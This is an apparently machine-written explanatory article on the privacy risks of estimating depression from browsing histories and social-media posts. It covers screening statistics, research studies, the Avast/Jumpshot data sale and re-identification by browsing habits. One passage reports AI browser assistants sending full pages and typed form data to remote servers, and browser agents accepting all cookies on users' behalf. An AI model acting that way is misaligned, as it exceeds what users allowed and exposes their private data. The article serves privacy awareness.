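# Privacy risks of inferring mental health from browsing history and social-media posts

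## What it means to infer mental health from online traces

Software can estimate whether a person is depressed, anxious or in low mood from the pages they open, the searches they type and the posts they write. Researchers study this method as a way to find illness early, but wellbeing apps, school monitoring software and advertising trackers can also use it. It raises a distinct privacy problem because a company can draw conclusions about the mental health of someone who has never mentioned it.

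In a hypothetical case, a woman installs a browser extension that finds discount codes. To recognise shops, the extension has to see the address of every page she opens. For a month it stores those addresses and the times of her visits, along with her social media posts. Many of the visits are between two and five in the morning, she has searched for "always tired", and she posts less than she used to. The extension's maker then runs the records through a model, which labels her "probably depressed". She may be depressed, or she may have started night shifts at a hospital. Nobody has asked her, and she does not know that the label exists.

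Radway, Robert and colleagues built something close to this for phones, an app called PRIVA-SEE, which they describe in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026). It requests ordinary permissions (contacts, location, photos, calendar and, on iPhones, reminders), uploads a small sample of the data to a server and has a language model guess sensitive things about the phone's owner. The app sends at most ten photos, favouring screenshots and folders with names like "private". The researchers deleted the data afterwards. The 465 people who ran the app on their own phones saw each guess and the model's stated reason for it, but a company doing the same thing for profit would have little reason to show its users anything.

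### Observing instead of asking

Passive inference means drawing a conclusion about a person from records of ordinary activity, without asking them anything at the time. Here the conclusion is a mental-health estimate, a score or label that software gives to a person's likely condition or mood. Researchers also call this passive sensing or digital phenotyping, mostly in work with phone sensors. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on emotional support for cancer survivors, traces that work to StudentLife, a study that found links between college students' phone-sensor data and their depression, stress and academic performance.

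The established alternative is a questionnaire, and this field often uses the PHQ-9. It has one question for each of the nine symptoms in the standard psychiatric definition of depression, which include low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. The person says how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the cut-offs that clinicians still use: 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. They chose round numbers partly so that clinicians would remember them.

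Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026), in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, collected both questionnaires and activity logs from the same 1,146 German adults. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire once a month for six months while software logged which sites and apps they used, when, and for how long. The researchers then compared each questionnaire with the previous two weeks of logs. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, and the person filling it in can see what it is about and choose to skip it or lie, whereas the logging software runs all day and records nothing explicitly about mood.

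### Screening, diagnosis and a bad week

A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more is a screening result. Screening quickly sorts a large group into people who need a closer look and people who probably do not. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that a particular person has a particular disorder. Kroenke and his co-authors expect the clinician to first rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania, which a questionnaire cannot do.

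Many people who score high on a depression questionnaire do not have major depression. In one study, mental health professionals interviewed 580 patients without seeing their scores on a nine-question questionnaire. A cut-off of 10 correctly classified 88% of the patients with major depression and 88% of those without it, which is good for nine questions. But only 41 of the 580 had major depression. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder, and 33 had no depressive disorder.

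The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which issues guidance on preventive care, recommends screening all adults for depression and following every positive result with further assessment to confirm the diagnosis (*Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, 2023). Researchers often skip this assessment when they count cases. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) warn in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that treating everyone above the screening cut-off as depressed can overstate how common depression is by a factor of two to three.

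The model behind a mental-health estimate has often learned from questionnaire scores, or from posts by people who describe themselves as depressed. An output of "probably depressed" is therefore usually a guess at what a screening test would find, not a diagnosis.

The World Health Organization's fact page *Depression* describes depressive episodes as lasting most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and distinguishes them from ordinary changes of mood. If someone posts miserably for three days after a break-up, software that analyzes those posts may correctly identify a low mood but still have no grounds for inferring a condition. Software can also miss an illness, since a person can be ill for months and post cheerfully throughout.

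### From records to a label, and from the label to an act

Before the label in the invented case affects anyone, a program reads the records, a model turns them into an estimate, somebody stores the estimate or passes it on, and somebody acts on it. The woman can lose privacy at each step.

Reading her browsing records exposes her to the extension's maker. She agreed to a tool for finding discounts, but the records include the addresses of pages visited, search queries, page titles, times and durations, much of which has nothing to do with discounts. Phone permissions have the same weakness. Radway and colleagues note that Android's consent prompt shows which resource an app is requesting but not why, and that neither Google nor Apple can verify what happens to the data on the developer's own servers. Inference also affects other people's privacy. PRIVA-SEE made guesses about participants'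 friends and contacts, who had installed nothing.

The model then produces a statement about her health that none of the records contained. Two kinds of program do this work.

To train a classifier, its makers collect records from many people whose condition they know, or think they know from a questionnaire, and reduce each person's records to a list of numbers. The German researchers, who were looking for associations, not trying to label individuals, computed 13 such numbers per device for each two-week window, including daily time on social media and the share of activity between midnight and six. Training a classifier finds the weighting of such numbers that best separates the group labeled depressed from the rest. The program then applies this weighting to a new person's numbers to produce a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be to count as a flag. A flag therefore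 means that the person's numbers resemble those of the group labeled depressed, but it doesn't explain the behavior behind them, such as why the person is awake at three in the morning.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly. Its operator can give it a person's posts and a question from a depression questionnaire, then ask how the person would answer. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 92 studies, describes the field's move from classifiers to these models, which can attempt the task with few or no labelled examples. This matters for privacy because someone can prompt a general model with only the target's own posts, without the dataset of people with known conditions needed to build a classifier.

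*Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (2026) gives an example of scoring one user for loss of pleasure, an item on another depression questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory. One method scored the item 1 because the user still seemed to enjoy things, citing a remark like "best story ever". The paper's own method first had a model write a profile of the user from earlier posts. The profile stated that this user jokes to soften embarrassment or stress, so the model discounted the cheerful remarks and raised the score to 2. A human reader might well do the same, but this reasoning can fit any evidence, since happy posts now count for little.

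Once stored, the estimate becomes a label that is easier to pass on than a month of browsing history, because it fits in one column of a customer table and anybody can understand it. Such labels may be sold or stolen, as location data has been. Radway and her co-authors recount that the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the company Gravy Analytics in 2024 for collecting and selling location data, including visits to medical offices, from roughly a billion devices, even where users had not consented. In 2025 hackers stole terabytes of such data from the same company.

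Someone then acts on the estimate. An app suggests a helpline, an advertiser bids to show her sleeping pills, or a school phones a parent. This may reveal the estimate to others, as when the advertisement appears on a computer her family shares. The estimate may also be wrong. Even when clinicians screen for suicide risk, a false positive may lead to unnecessary referral and treatment, labelling, anxiety and stigma, according to the USPSTF.

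### Data a person gives and data others derive

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from an advisory body of European data protection regulators, distinguish three kinds of data. The first is data that people provide, such as the woman's answers if she filled in a PHQ-9 for her doctor. The second is data that others observe about them, such as the extension's log, and the third is data that others derive or infer, such as the label. The guidelines' example of the third is someone's state of health, worked out from food-shopping records combined with data on the energy content of the food.

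Inferred data is harder to notice because the person takes no part in making it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) observes that users rarely see what a language model infers or could infer about them, and so find it hard to say how they feel about it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal attributes a language model could work out from each, and the participants did little better than chance. The texts were synthetic and the attributes were things like age, income and place of birth, so the result carries over to mental health only by analogy. Still, there is little reason to expect people to be better at spotting signs of depression in their own search history than signs of age in a paragraph.

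An inference is also awkward to contest. If a form gives her birth year as 1980 and that is wrong, she can prove it. But "probably depressed" means that she resembles people who are depressed, which can be true even if she is perfectly well. To rebut it, she would have to disclose more about herself, perhaps her shift rota or the questionnaire answers that nobody had asked her for.

Deleting a post does not delete the estimate made from it, which stays wherever somebody stored it, and a model may reach the same estimate again from what remains. Rewording a post to hide a personal attribute also works poorly. When participants in *Beyond PII* learned which attribute a text gave away and tried to rewrite it, they blocked the inference in just 28% of cases. Most paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. Vaguer or more ambiguous wording worked better.

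### The case for passive screening

The argument for such inference starts with how many people the present system misses. The USPSTF cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified. *Unveiling the hidden burden* (Barr, Head and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 64% of people in England with clinical signs of depression in 2019 were undiagnosed, with higher shares in deprived areas and among the youngest and oldest adults. That figure probably overstates missed illness, because "clinical signs" meant a low score on a short survey, and some people who are not depressed also score low. The paper also cites an earlier estimate of 36% for England, which would still mean that a great many people go undiagnosed.

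In *Delays in diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorder among young adults*, Xu, Pletta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 871 Americans aged 18 to 35 who remembered at least one depressive episode. About 46% had never received a diagnosis. Among those who had, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was three years.

Passive screening doesn't require people to suspect that they are ill, book an appointment or answer honestly on a form, all of which depression makes harder. Software can also track changes between appointments, whereas a questionnaire covers two weeks at a time. Chen and co-authors add that screening social-media posts can reach people whom health services serve badly or who hesitate to seek care, though they also found that few studies had tried language models in real healthcare settings. The underlying signal is also unreliable. *OAK-Mind* (2026), which estimates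 changes in mental health from phone and wearable data, acknowledges that studies do not consistently find the expected links between behaviour and later symptoms.

Whether identifying more people would help them depends on whether they can get care and how the label is used. FORUT's *world mental health today*, a summary of World Health Organization figures, puts the share of people with depression who receive adequate treatment at 9%, and flagging more people does not increase the supply of care. The case for identifying people is stronger where care exists. In the American survey, 27% had never sought treatment, while nearly 94% of those who did seek it received some, so much of the difficulty for this group came before they first asked for help. An app that detects signs of a bad month and offers its user a questionnaire could plausibly help some of them. The discount-code extension makes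 the same inference, but if its maker sells the label to an advertiser, the user gets none of that benefit.

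## What the software reads and why removing names does not hide the person

The maker of the discount-code extension never has to ask the woman about her health, because her browsing records already contain a good deal about it. One invented night of these records, with shortened addresses, might look like this:

| Time | Length | Address | Page title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:11 | 3 min | `hospital/staff/rota?ward=7&shift=night` | Ward 7: night rota |
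| 02:15 | 1 min | `search?q=always+tired+cant+sleep+in+day` | always tired cant sleep in day |
| 02:16 | 9 min | `healthsite/mood/depressed-or-exhausted` | Am I depressed or just exhausted? |
| 02:26 | 4 min | `healthsite/phq-9/result?score=14` | Your result |
| 02:31 | 1 min | `search?q=sertraline+night+shifts` | sertraline night shifts |
| 02:32 | 12 min | `forum/thread/8841` | Sertraline while breastfeeding? |
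| 02:45 | 2 min | `maps/route?from=14+elm+road&to=northside+counselling` | 14 Elm Road to Northside Counselling |
| 02:48 | 5 min | `northside-counselling/book` | Choose a first appointment |
| 02:54 | 41 min | `video/watch?v=k7Qx2` | Rain sounds for deep sleep |
| 03:36 | 20 sec | `social/j.marlow.88/edit-profile` | Edit your profile |

The web address reveals more than any other field. Its domain identifies the site, and the domains alone include those of a hospital, a health site and a counselling service. The rest identifies the page and, on many sites, includes what the user has just typed or chosen. This log therefore contains her ward, her PHQ-9 score of 14 and a route that probably starts at her home.

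Her search queries are in her own words and may include things she has told nobody. Sertraline is an antidepressant, so her query about it suggests that she takes it or is thinking about it. Page titles can show what a page is about when its address doesn't. The forum address contains only a thread number, but the title refers to a drug and a baby. Titles can be sensitive enough to concern regulators. California's attorney general, for example, pursued the publisher Healthline for sharing health-article titles with advertisers.

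A single visit at 02:16 means little, but a month of visits shows roughly when she sleeps and when that changes. Visit durations help separate pages she read from pages she opened by accident, though the 41 minutes of rain sounds may only mean that she fell asleep with the laptop open.

None of this shows that she is depressed, because night shifts could explain the late hours and some of her PHQ-9 score. The log includes the rota, but a program that only counts activity after midnight would not use it.

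Some software stores the full contents of each page a person visits, as well as its address and title. *Puda* (2026) describes one such system, which lets people build datasets about themselves. It records from the browser because one recorder there can follow a person across many online services, though not into separate phone apps. The paper classes these raw logs as the most sensitive data in the system.

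### What a social-media account adds

Social-media data includes what a person writes and whom they know. Anyone can read public posts. The recipient and usually the platform can read private messages. End-to-end encryption keeps the platform from reading them, but a browser extension with access to the page can read them once the browser has decrypted them. Deleting a draft before posting may not keep it private, because the page may send text to the platform as the user types, and an extension can read the text box directly.

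Liking a post takes almost no effort, so people like a great many and seldom think about what their likes reveal together. Someone who has never written a word about self-harm may have liked forty posts about recovering from it. Timestamps work as they do in browsing records, and they also show when someone starts posting less.

Posts also reveal information about other people. If the woman writes "so proud of Ana, one month out of hospital", she discloses Ana's hospital stay, even if Ana has no account. Tags, replies and photographs reveal such information on a larger scale.

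### Who can get at the records

A browser extension has perhaps the best view. As Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, an extension runs a background program whenever it is active, and this program can insert small scripts into every page the user opens. The scripts read the page and pass what they find to the background program, which can send it to the maker's server. The browser asks for permission at installation, but a legitimate discount finder may need the same broad permission as a spying tool. The invented extension has real counterparts. Vekaria and colleagues list PayPal's Honey and Capital One Shopping, which both look for discounts, among the extensions that earlier researchers found sending out the addresses of pages users visit.

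Antivirus software reads the web addresses a user visits to check for dangerous sites. Browser makers can also hold a copy of a user's history, because syncing it between a phone and a laptop usually sends it through the company's servers. Many platforms let users download their account history. Researchers ask volunteers for these files, and anyone who knows the account password, such as a partner, may be able to request one.

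Internet providers, employers and schools can log traffic on the networks they run. When a site encrypts its connection, the network operator sees the domain but not the rest of the address, according to *Browsing Histories* (2017) by SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group. In the woman's case, encryption would hide the score, the queries and the home address, but the operator would still see a visit to a counselling service at 02:48. SHARE Foundation adds that many countries required providers to keep such logs for between six months and two years.

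Website owners embed trackers, which are scripts from other companies, mostly for advertising and visitor statistics. Each tracker collects data only on the sites that carry it, but some are on a great many. Google's AdSense script is on more than 51 million websites, including a fifth of the million most popular, according to figures in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The amount of tracking also depends on what the visitor clicks. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared two AI agents browsing the web with simple automated visits to the same pages. On pages that blocked neither kind of visitor, the agents met 1.47 and 1.62 times as many tracking organisations as the simple visits did, partly because they responded to consent banners.

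A company can collect social-media posts through the platform's programming interface, which supplies posts to approved software under the platform's terms. It can also scrape posts by running a program that loads public pages and copies them. Scraping needs no cooperation from the author or the platform. It misses private messages and drafts, but the copies remain after the author deletes the original.

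### AI assistants and browsers that remember

An AI assistant that summarises web pages has to read their content, not just their addresses. Vekaria and colleagues tested ten popular assistants that run as browser extensions (the conference version of *Big Help or Big Brother?* covers nine). They opened public and private pages, including a university health portal, asked each assistant questions and recorded the traffic leaving the browser.

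All but one of the assistants relied on remote servers to produce answers, and some started on their own when the user ran a search. Several sent the full page, which included medical histories and diagnoses, according to UC Davis, Vekaria's university. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a social security number on a tax site. Merlin and another assistant, Sider, sent user identifiers to Google Analytics, and Merlin also sent the user's question.

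Perplexity's assistant instead sent the page's address to Perplexity's servers, which fetched the page. Those servers were not logged in as the user, so for a private page they got only what a stranger would see. Vekaria told UC Davis that Perplexity's was the most private assistant in the study, although the address still left the device.

AI agents that operate the browser on a user's behalf raise the same issue. Researchers examined eight agents from 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's own browser, Comet. Seven ran their language model on the provider's servers and so sent the provider details of every page visited, according to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choites*. Four accepted all cookies in at least one test, even though the button to refuse them was just as easy to reach. A user who would have refused can therefore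 end up with more trackers by using an agent.

Some products also keep a memory of what the user has read, as OpenAI's browser, Atlas, did for users who opted in. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Atlas*, its servers summarised each page and then immediately deleted the page contents. The software used the summaries to write "browser memories", short statements about the user such as an interest in specialty tea, and the summaries were deleted within seven days. Users could view and delete the memories, and on recent Macs they could have the summarising done on their own device. OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026 and moved its browsing functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

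OpenAI designed filters to keep medical records out of those summaries. But the woman's log contains only searches, an article, a forum thread and a booking page, not medical records. A memory such as "the user often looks up tiredness at night" might pass such a filter, even though it already suggests something about her mental health.

When a user switches on AI history search in Chrome, the browser saves the contents of visited pages in encrypted form on the user's own computer, according to Google's help page *Search your browsing history in Chrome with AI*. An earlier version of the page stated that searches, the best-matching pages and their contents went to Google, where human reviewers might see them, but the current version omits this. Gemini in Chrome, Google's assistant, can also find pages a user has visited before, but only for people who sign in and sync their browsing history.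 The two features can therefore store the records in different places.

### Avast and Jumpshot

The most detailed public account of a trade in browsing records is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 *Complaint* about the antivirus company Avast and its subsidiary Jumpshot. Avast settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

According to the FTC, Avast gathered browsing records through two browser extensions, its own browser, and antivirus software for Windows and Android. It collected the addresses of pages and of items loading in the background, search queries, and the values of cookies set by other companies. From 2014 to January 2020, Jumpshot sold this information to more than 100 buyers, including advertisers, investment firms, consultancies and data brokers, and earned tens of millions of dollars. It never deleted any of the data, and by the end it held more than eight petabytes,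 or eight million gigabytes.

Avast had marketed the same products as protection, promising on one download page to "Stop anyone and everyone from getting to your computer." In 2015 the company's chief technology officer wrote on its web forum that customers would receive only aggregated results, and only for sites with at least 20 observed users. Avast's privacy policy did not mention the sales until October 2018, and later versions described the data as anonymous.

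Avast ran the records through an algorithm meant to remove identifying details, but Jumpshot still sold a list of individual visits, each with the page address, a precise timestamp, the type of device and browser, and the city. Most of its products also attached a permanent identifier to each browser, so a buyer could follow one unnamed person from site to site for years.

A buyer could often use its own records to find the name behind an identifier. Suppose a shop buys the data, and its order records show that a customer paid for a lamp at 14:03:07. If the data contains only one identifier for a visit to the shop's payment page at that second, the shop can link the customer's name to that identifier and to every other page recorded under it, which might include a counselling service's website. The FTC alleged that such matching was the whole purpose of some Jumpshot products. In a contract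 worth about $2 million a year, Jumpshot agreed to give the advertising group Omnicom every click from half of Jumpshot's users in six countries, and allowed Omnicom to match the identifiers with those of data brokers.

Some of Jumpshot's contracts, including one with the data company LiveRamp, did not forbid re-identification (linking nameless records back to a particular person). Others forbade attaching details such as a home address but let buyers attach other information about the same user. Jumpshot did not check whether buyers complied.

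The FTC also examined a sample of 100 of the trillions of entries Avast had kept. It included a paper on breast cancer symptoms, Google Maps directions between two places, and a link to a French dating site containing a member's unique ID. The data presumably included people with logs like the woman's, though the FTC did not allege that any buyer had estimated anyone's mental health.

In 2019 Avast asked users of some of its other antivirus products to agree to the collection and sale of their de-identified records, and fewer than half did. Google banned the extensions from its Chrome store that year, and Jumpshot closed in January 2020. Avast told SecurityWeek that it had shut the subsidiary voluntarily, while the FTC says the closure came after the agency had formally demanded information.

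The order became final in June 2024. Avast may no longer sell or license browsing data from its own products for advertising, or models built from that data. It must get people's express consent before doing so with data from products under other brands. It also had to delete the data Jumpshot had received, along with any algorithms derived from it, and tell the buyers to do the same. Avast must also pay $16.5 million and run a privacy programme with outside assessments every two years for 20 years, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). The order's definition of browsing information includes form values, meaning what people type into boxes on a page. In a statement with the order, the FTC's then chair, Khan, called browsing data intrinsically sensitive and wrote that it can reveal job rejections and gambling addiction.

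Compensation reached few of the people affected. The FTC notified 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast antivirus software, and 103,152 with valid claims shared nearly $15.3 million, about $148 each. People who had used only the free products could not claim. The order binds Avast but not the companies that bought its data, so nobody outside those companies can be sure that their copies of six years of data are gone.

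### Singling people out by habit

Jumpshot's permanent identifier made matching easy, but browsing habits can single people out without one. Oliveira and colleagues studied 2,148 German internet users in October 2018, a group that matched the country's internet users under 65 by age and sex. They made 9,151,243 visits to 49,918 domains. The researchers used only domains, so they would have seen the name of the woman's health site but not her PHQ-9 score.

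The researchers listed each user's most visited domains, ignoring the order, and counted how many lists were unique. With four domains per list, 95% of users had a unique list. A single domain rarely identified anyone, since more than 80% of users shared their most visited domain with somebody else. On average, 2.45 domains from a person's list were enough to distinguish that person from everyone else in the data. Even when the researchers kept only visits to the 100 most popular domains, 82% of users had a unique list of five.

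A unique list is useful for tracking only if it stays recognisable, so the researchers also tested whether they could find the same people again. They made a list from a set number of hours of each person's browsing, then tried to match it to lists from the next period of the same length. With ten hours in each period, they found 60% of people using lists of five domains, 80% using ten and 90% using fifteen. With two hours in each period and lists of fifteen domains, they still found 65%. The 80% figure in the paper's summary is for lists of ten domains, although it appears close to the 95% figure, which is for four.

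The two stretches were next to each other, and Oliveira and colleagues leave open how well the lists hold up over longer gaps. The group was also small. Picking one person out of 2,148 takes about 11 yes-or-no questions that each halve the group, while picking one out of the 100 million consumers Jumpshot advertised takes about 27. In a pool that size, many more people would share the same four domains. But Jumpshot's buyers also had full web addresses, exact times and cities, each of which narrows the group much faster than a domain does.

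### Two months of a journalist's browsing

Matching lists links two sets of records to the same person but does not give that person's name. Often the name is already in the records, as in the profile address at the end of the woman's log. Tactical Tech, a Berlin non-profit that studies technology and society, and SHARE Lab, the research group of the SHARE Foundation, tried this with two months of browsing history from a Swiss journalist they call Mr J. He volunteered his data in 2015, and a year later the researchers spent a week investigating it along with other datasets.

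The researchers found Mr J's real name within minutes by sorting the Facebook profile pages he had visited. The web addresses of those pages also let them reconstruct part of his network of friends. People usually contact the owner once they choose an Airbnb flat, and that step appears in their browsing history. The researchers used it to find the flat in Singapore where Mr J had stayed, including a photograph of the bed. The Google Maps web addresses contained the routes he had looked up and the places he had zoomed in on. A chart of his activity by hour distinguished his travels from his more regular weeks at home, and showed his usual lunch break and a probable week's holiday in May.

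They needed only the web addresses for most of this. They also used a Google language-analysis tool to pick out the people, places and topics in the text of a page he had read. Today's language models can do far more with the same text.

SHARE Foundation also tells one morning of the history as a story, in which Mr J opens two sites with job-interview tips and about an hour later his thoughts "wander off to the matter of mid-life crisis". The records show that he read about a mid-life crisis, but the researchers added the wandering thoughts. He was a journalist, and his other reading that spring, on war mercenaries and migrant workers, could have been for articles. In a companion piece, *Hakuna Metadata*, the digital-rights association EDRi warns that anyone who profiles people from such records has to fill the gaps with assumptions, which can be wrong. The researchers could confirm Mr J's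 name against his Facebook profile, but they had nothing in the history to check his mood against.

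## Estimating depression from browsing and search records

To test whether browsing history can indicate depression, psychologists and computer scientists collect people's browsing logs and ask the same people to fill in a depression questionnaire. They then look for differences between the logs of high and low scorers.

### From a log to an estimate

Researchers first have to collect the records. Wang and colleagues studied 1,146 German adults from an online survey panel and logged their activity with tracking software. Other researchers ask volunteers to export their own history, for instance through Google's Takeout service, which covers every device where the person was signed in. A university can also use its own network logs, which don't require students to install anything.

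The researchers then match the records to the period the questionnaire covers, as Wang and colleagues did with their two-week windows. Other teams have tried windows of up to several years. A longer window provides more data, but most of it comes from outside the period the questionnaire covers.

Next, researchers turn each person's records into numbers, called features, which takes judgement. A log doesn't mark where one sitting ends and another begins, so Wang and colleagues started a new session after 30 minutes without activity. They sorted 3,691 websites and 1,001 apps, partly by hand, into eight categories such as news, shopping and games. They also discarded 143 of the 538 stretches of computer use longer than four hours, judging that the computer had been left idle. The 41 minutes of rain sounds in the invented woman's log would pass this check and count as entertainment, even if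 she slept through them.

Researchers then fit a classifier or regression model that estimates how much the questionnaire score rises or falls with each feature while the others stay the same.

The last step is to test the model on people whose records were not used to train it. Researchers with few participants often use five-fold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group.

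Many researchers stop before this last step because they want to know how depression affects behaviour, not to label individuals. They find an association, which describes averages across a group. Even a real association can be nearly useless for guessing whether one member of the group has symptoms, because people with and without symptoms behave so similarly.

### Six months of German browsing

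Wang and colleagues reported only associations. They analyzed the use of sites and apps, not single pages, so they could see that someone spent ten minutes on a news site but not which story it was. The tracking software probably supplied more detail. For *Stress Bytes*, a study of stress in what appears to be the same panel, Belal, Luong and colleagues (2025) had full web addresses for 47 million visits over seven months.

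In one analysis, Wang and colleagues compared people whose PHQ-9 scores averaged 10 or more over the six months with people whose scores averaged 5 or less, leaving out everyone in between. They analyzed phone and computer data separately because only 272 participants supplied both.

| Average per person | Phone, high scores | Phone, low scores | Computer, high scores | Computer, low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
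| Share of activity from midnight to 6 a.m. | 14.8% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Length of a session | 55 min | 42 min | 76 min | 74 min |
| Entertainment per day | 22 min | 13 min | 24 min | 20 min |
| Social media per day | 34 min | 25 min | 21 min | 16 min |
| Messaging per day | 22 min | 16 min | 1 min | 2 min |
| News per day | 2 min | 3 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Shopping per day | 3 min | 4 min | 12 min | 10 min |
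| Adult content per day | under 1 min | 1 min | 1 min | 5 min |

On phones, the differences in the first five rows were statistically significant. The differences in night-time activity, session length and entertainment were also significant in a second test that is less sensitive to a few very heavy users, but those in social media and messaging were not. On computers, only the difference in adult content was significant, and it was not significant in the second test.

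The researchers also ran regressions for overall PHQ-9 severity, symptoms of thought and feeling (such as low mood and worthlessness) and bodily symptoms (such as poor sleep and fatigue). People who used their phones more at night tended to have greater overall severity, and those who used them more for entertainment tended to have more symptoms of thought and feeling. But on computers, people with more bodily symptoms tended to spend less time on news, shopping and adult content, though slightly more on entertainment. Wang and colleagues suggest that exhausted people may stop sitting at a desk but can still use a phone lying down.

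If the reversal is real, a tracker that sees only one of a person's devices could easily draw the wrong conclusion. But the evidence for it is thin. In the table, the high-scoring group spent slightly more time on news and shopping on computers, not less. This doesn't strictly contradict the regressions, which measure something different, but it doesn't support them either. The regressions also tested 78 possible links (13 features, three kinds of symptom, two devices) without correcting for the number of tests. Seven were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

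The finding about night-time phone use is better supported. It appeared in both analyses, and in an exploratory check the same people reported worse symptoms in months when more of their phone use than usual fell at night. The study can't show whether low mood leads people to use their phones at night or whether using them at night disrupts sleep and worsens mood. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and whether someone was a morning or evening person, but not for shift work, so the invented woman's night-time phone use would have looked like a symptom even though her job explained it.

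### What a tenth of the variation is worth

Wang and colleagues' models had a marginal R-squared of 0.03 to 0.10, meaning that they accounted for 3% to 10% of the variation in scores. This figure leaves out what the researchers knew about each participant's usual level of symptoms.

Suppose the top figure, 10%, applied to the plain PHQ-9 total, which averaged 6.2 in this panel with a standard deviation of 5.7. Guessing 6.2 for every participant would typically be wrong by 5.7 points. A model that explained 10% of the variation would reduce the typical error to 5.4 points, and one that explained 3% would reduce it to 5.6. The PHQ-9's cut-offs for mild, moderate and moderately severe symptoms are only five points apart, so such a model would be little help in placing one person in a band.

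Even the 10% overstates what the browsing data contributes, because it also includes the contributions of age, gender, income and morning or evening preference. In the phone model for overall severity, the gap between women and men was 0.27 on the researchers' scale. The gap between someone who used their phone only at night and someone who never used it at night would be 0.28, and hardly anyone is at either extreme.

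The paper also gives a much higher "conditional" R-squared of 0.42 to 0.76, which takes into account each participant's usual level of symptoms, known from the repeated questionnaires. Depression scores in the panel were fairly stable, with 79% of the variation lying between people and the rest between months, so anyone with a person's earlier scores can predict the next one quite well without browsing data. The maker of a discount-code extension doesn't have those earlier scores, so the conditional figure doesn't show how well it could estimate depression from browsing.

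The groups overlap just as much on single features. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen phone user from the high-scoring group will have a larger night-time share than one from the low-scoring group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, even though this comparison leaves out everyone with middling scores.

Browsing records can still reveal a lot about a person's mental health. Wang and colleagues reduced each fortnight to 13 averages, which lose the rare, explicit items that show a person's condition. The invented woman's log contains a web address that includes her PHQ-9 score, so anyone who reads that line can learn it without a model.

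### The emotional tone of what people read

Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, analysed the text of the pages people visited. In the first study, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days, and in the second, 447 people browsed for 30 minutes on one day. Participants then submitted their Firefox histories. The researchers fetched the text of each page, nearly always within 24 hours, and scored it with a word list that rates how positive or negative words are. Anyone with a list of addresses could do the same for public pages, so leaving page contents out of a log protects privacy less than one might expect.

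People who read more negative text reported more symptoms, but the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.14, so tone accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The link was equally strong for anxiety and depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts, so reading negative pages would not point to depression in particular. Positive text had no consistent link to symptoms. The word list does not account for context, so a comforting article about bereavement may well score as negative.

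These two studies show associations. To test causation, Kelly and Sharot ran an experiment with 102 people. They gave 55 of them two very negative web pages to read and the other 47 two neutral ones, and asked about their mood before and after. The negative-page group was in a worse mood afterwards (a regression coefficient of −0.50). Which pages people read explained about 15% of the variation in mood that remained after allowing for earlier mood, age and gender. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the negative-page group chose more negative pages, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.026 for the neutral group.

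Reading negative content can lower mood, and lowered mood can steer what people read next. MIT News announced the work under the headline "Browsing negative content online makes mental health struggles worse", which goes further than the experiment. Kelly and Sharot changed mood for a few minutes. They chose mood because symptoms of mental illness are hard to shift that quickly, and they only suggest that repeated changes might add up. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, since they rated their mood just after reading something grim.

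The effect makes it harder to infer mood from a browsing log, because a run of bleak pages may reflect a low mood, cause one, or come from someone's work, as Mr J's reading on war mercenaries may have done.

In a later study, *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026), 145 adults let software take a screenshot of their phone every five seconds while it was in use, for up to a year. This produced 111 million images, including messages and email. A program rated how positive or negative each image looked, though its ratings agreed only fairly well with those of human judges. Every two weeks the participants filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety.

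When a person's screen was more negative than usual for them, their next depression score tended to be higher. People whose screens were generally more negative than other people's were no more depressed. This seems to conflict with the 2024 result, but a sample of 145 would usually miss a correlation as weak as 0.13, and images of a whole phone screen differ from the text of web pages.

The average effect within a person was small, 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 60. It varied so much between people that the model estimated the opposite relationship for roughly four in ten. For anxiety, negative tone made a difference only in combination with how calm or exciting the images were. The word "predict" in the title means that the screens were recorded before the questionnaires were answered. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether their model could identify depressed people whose data had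 not been used to build it. To use the finding, a company would need months of a person's screens to learn what is normal for them, and even then it would not know whether a change indicated more or less depression.

### Search and video histories

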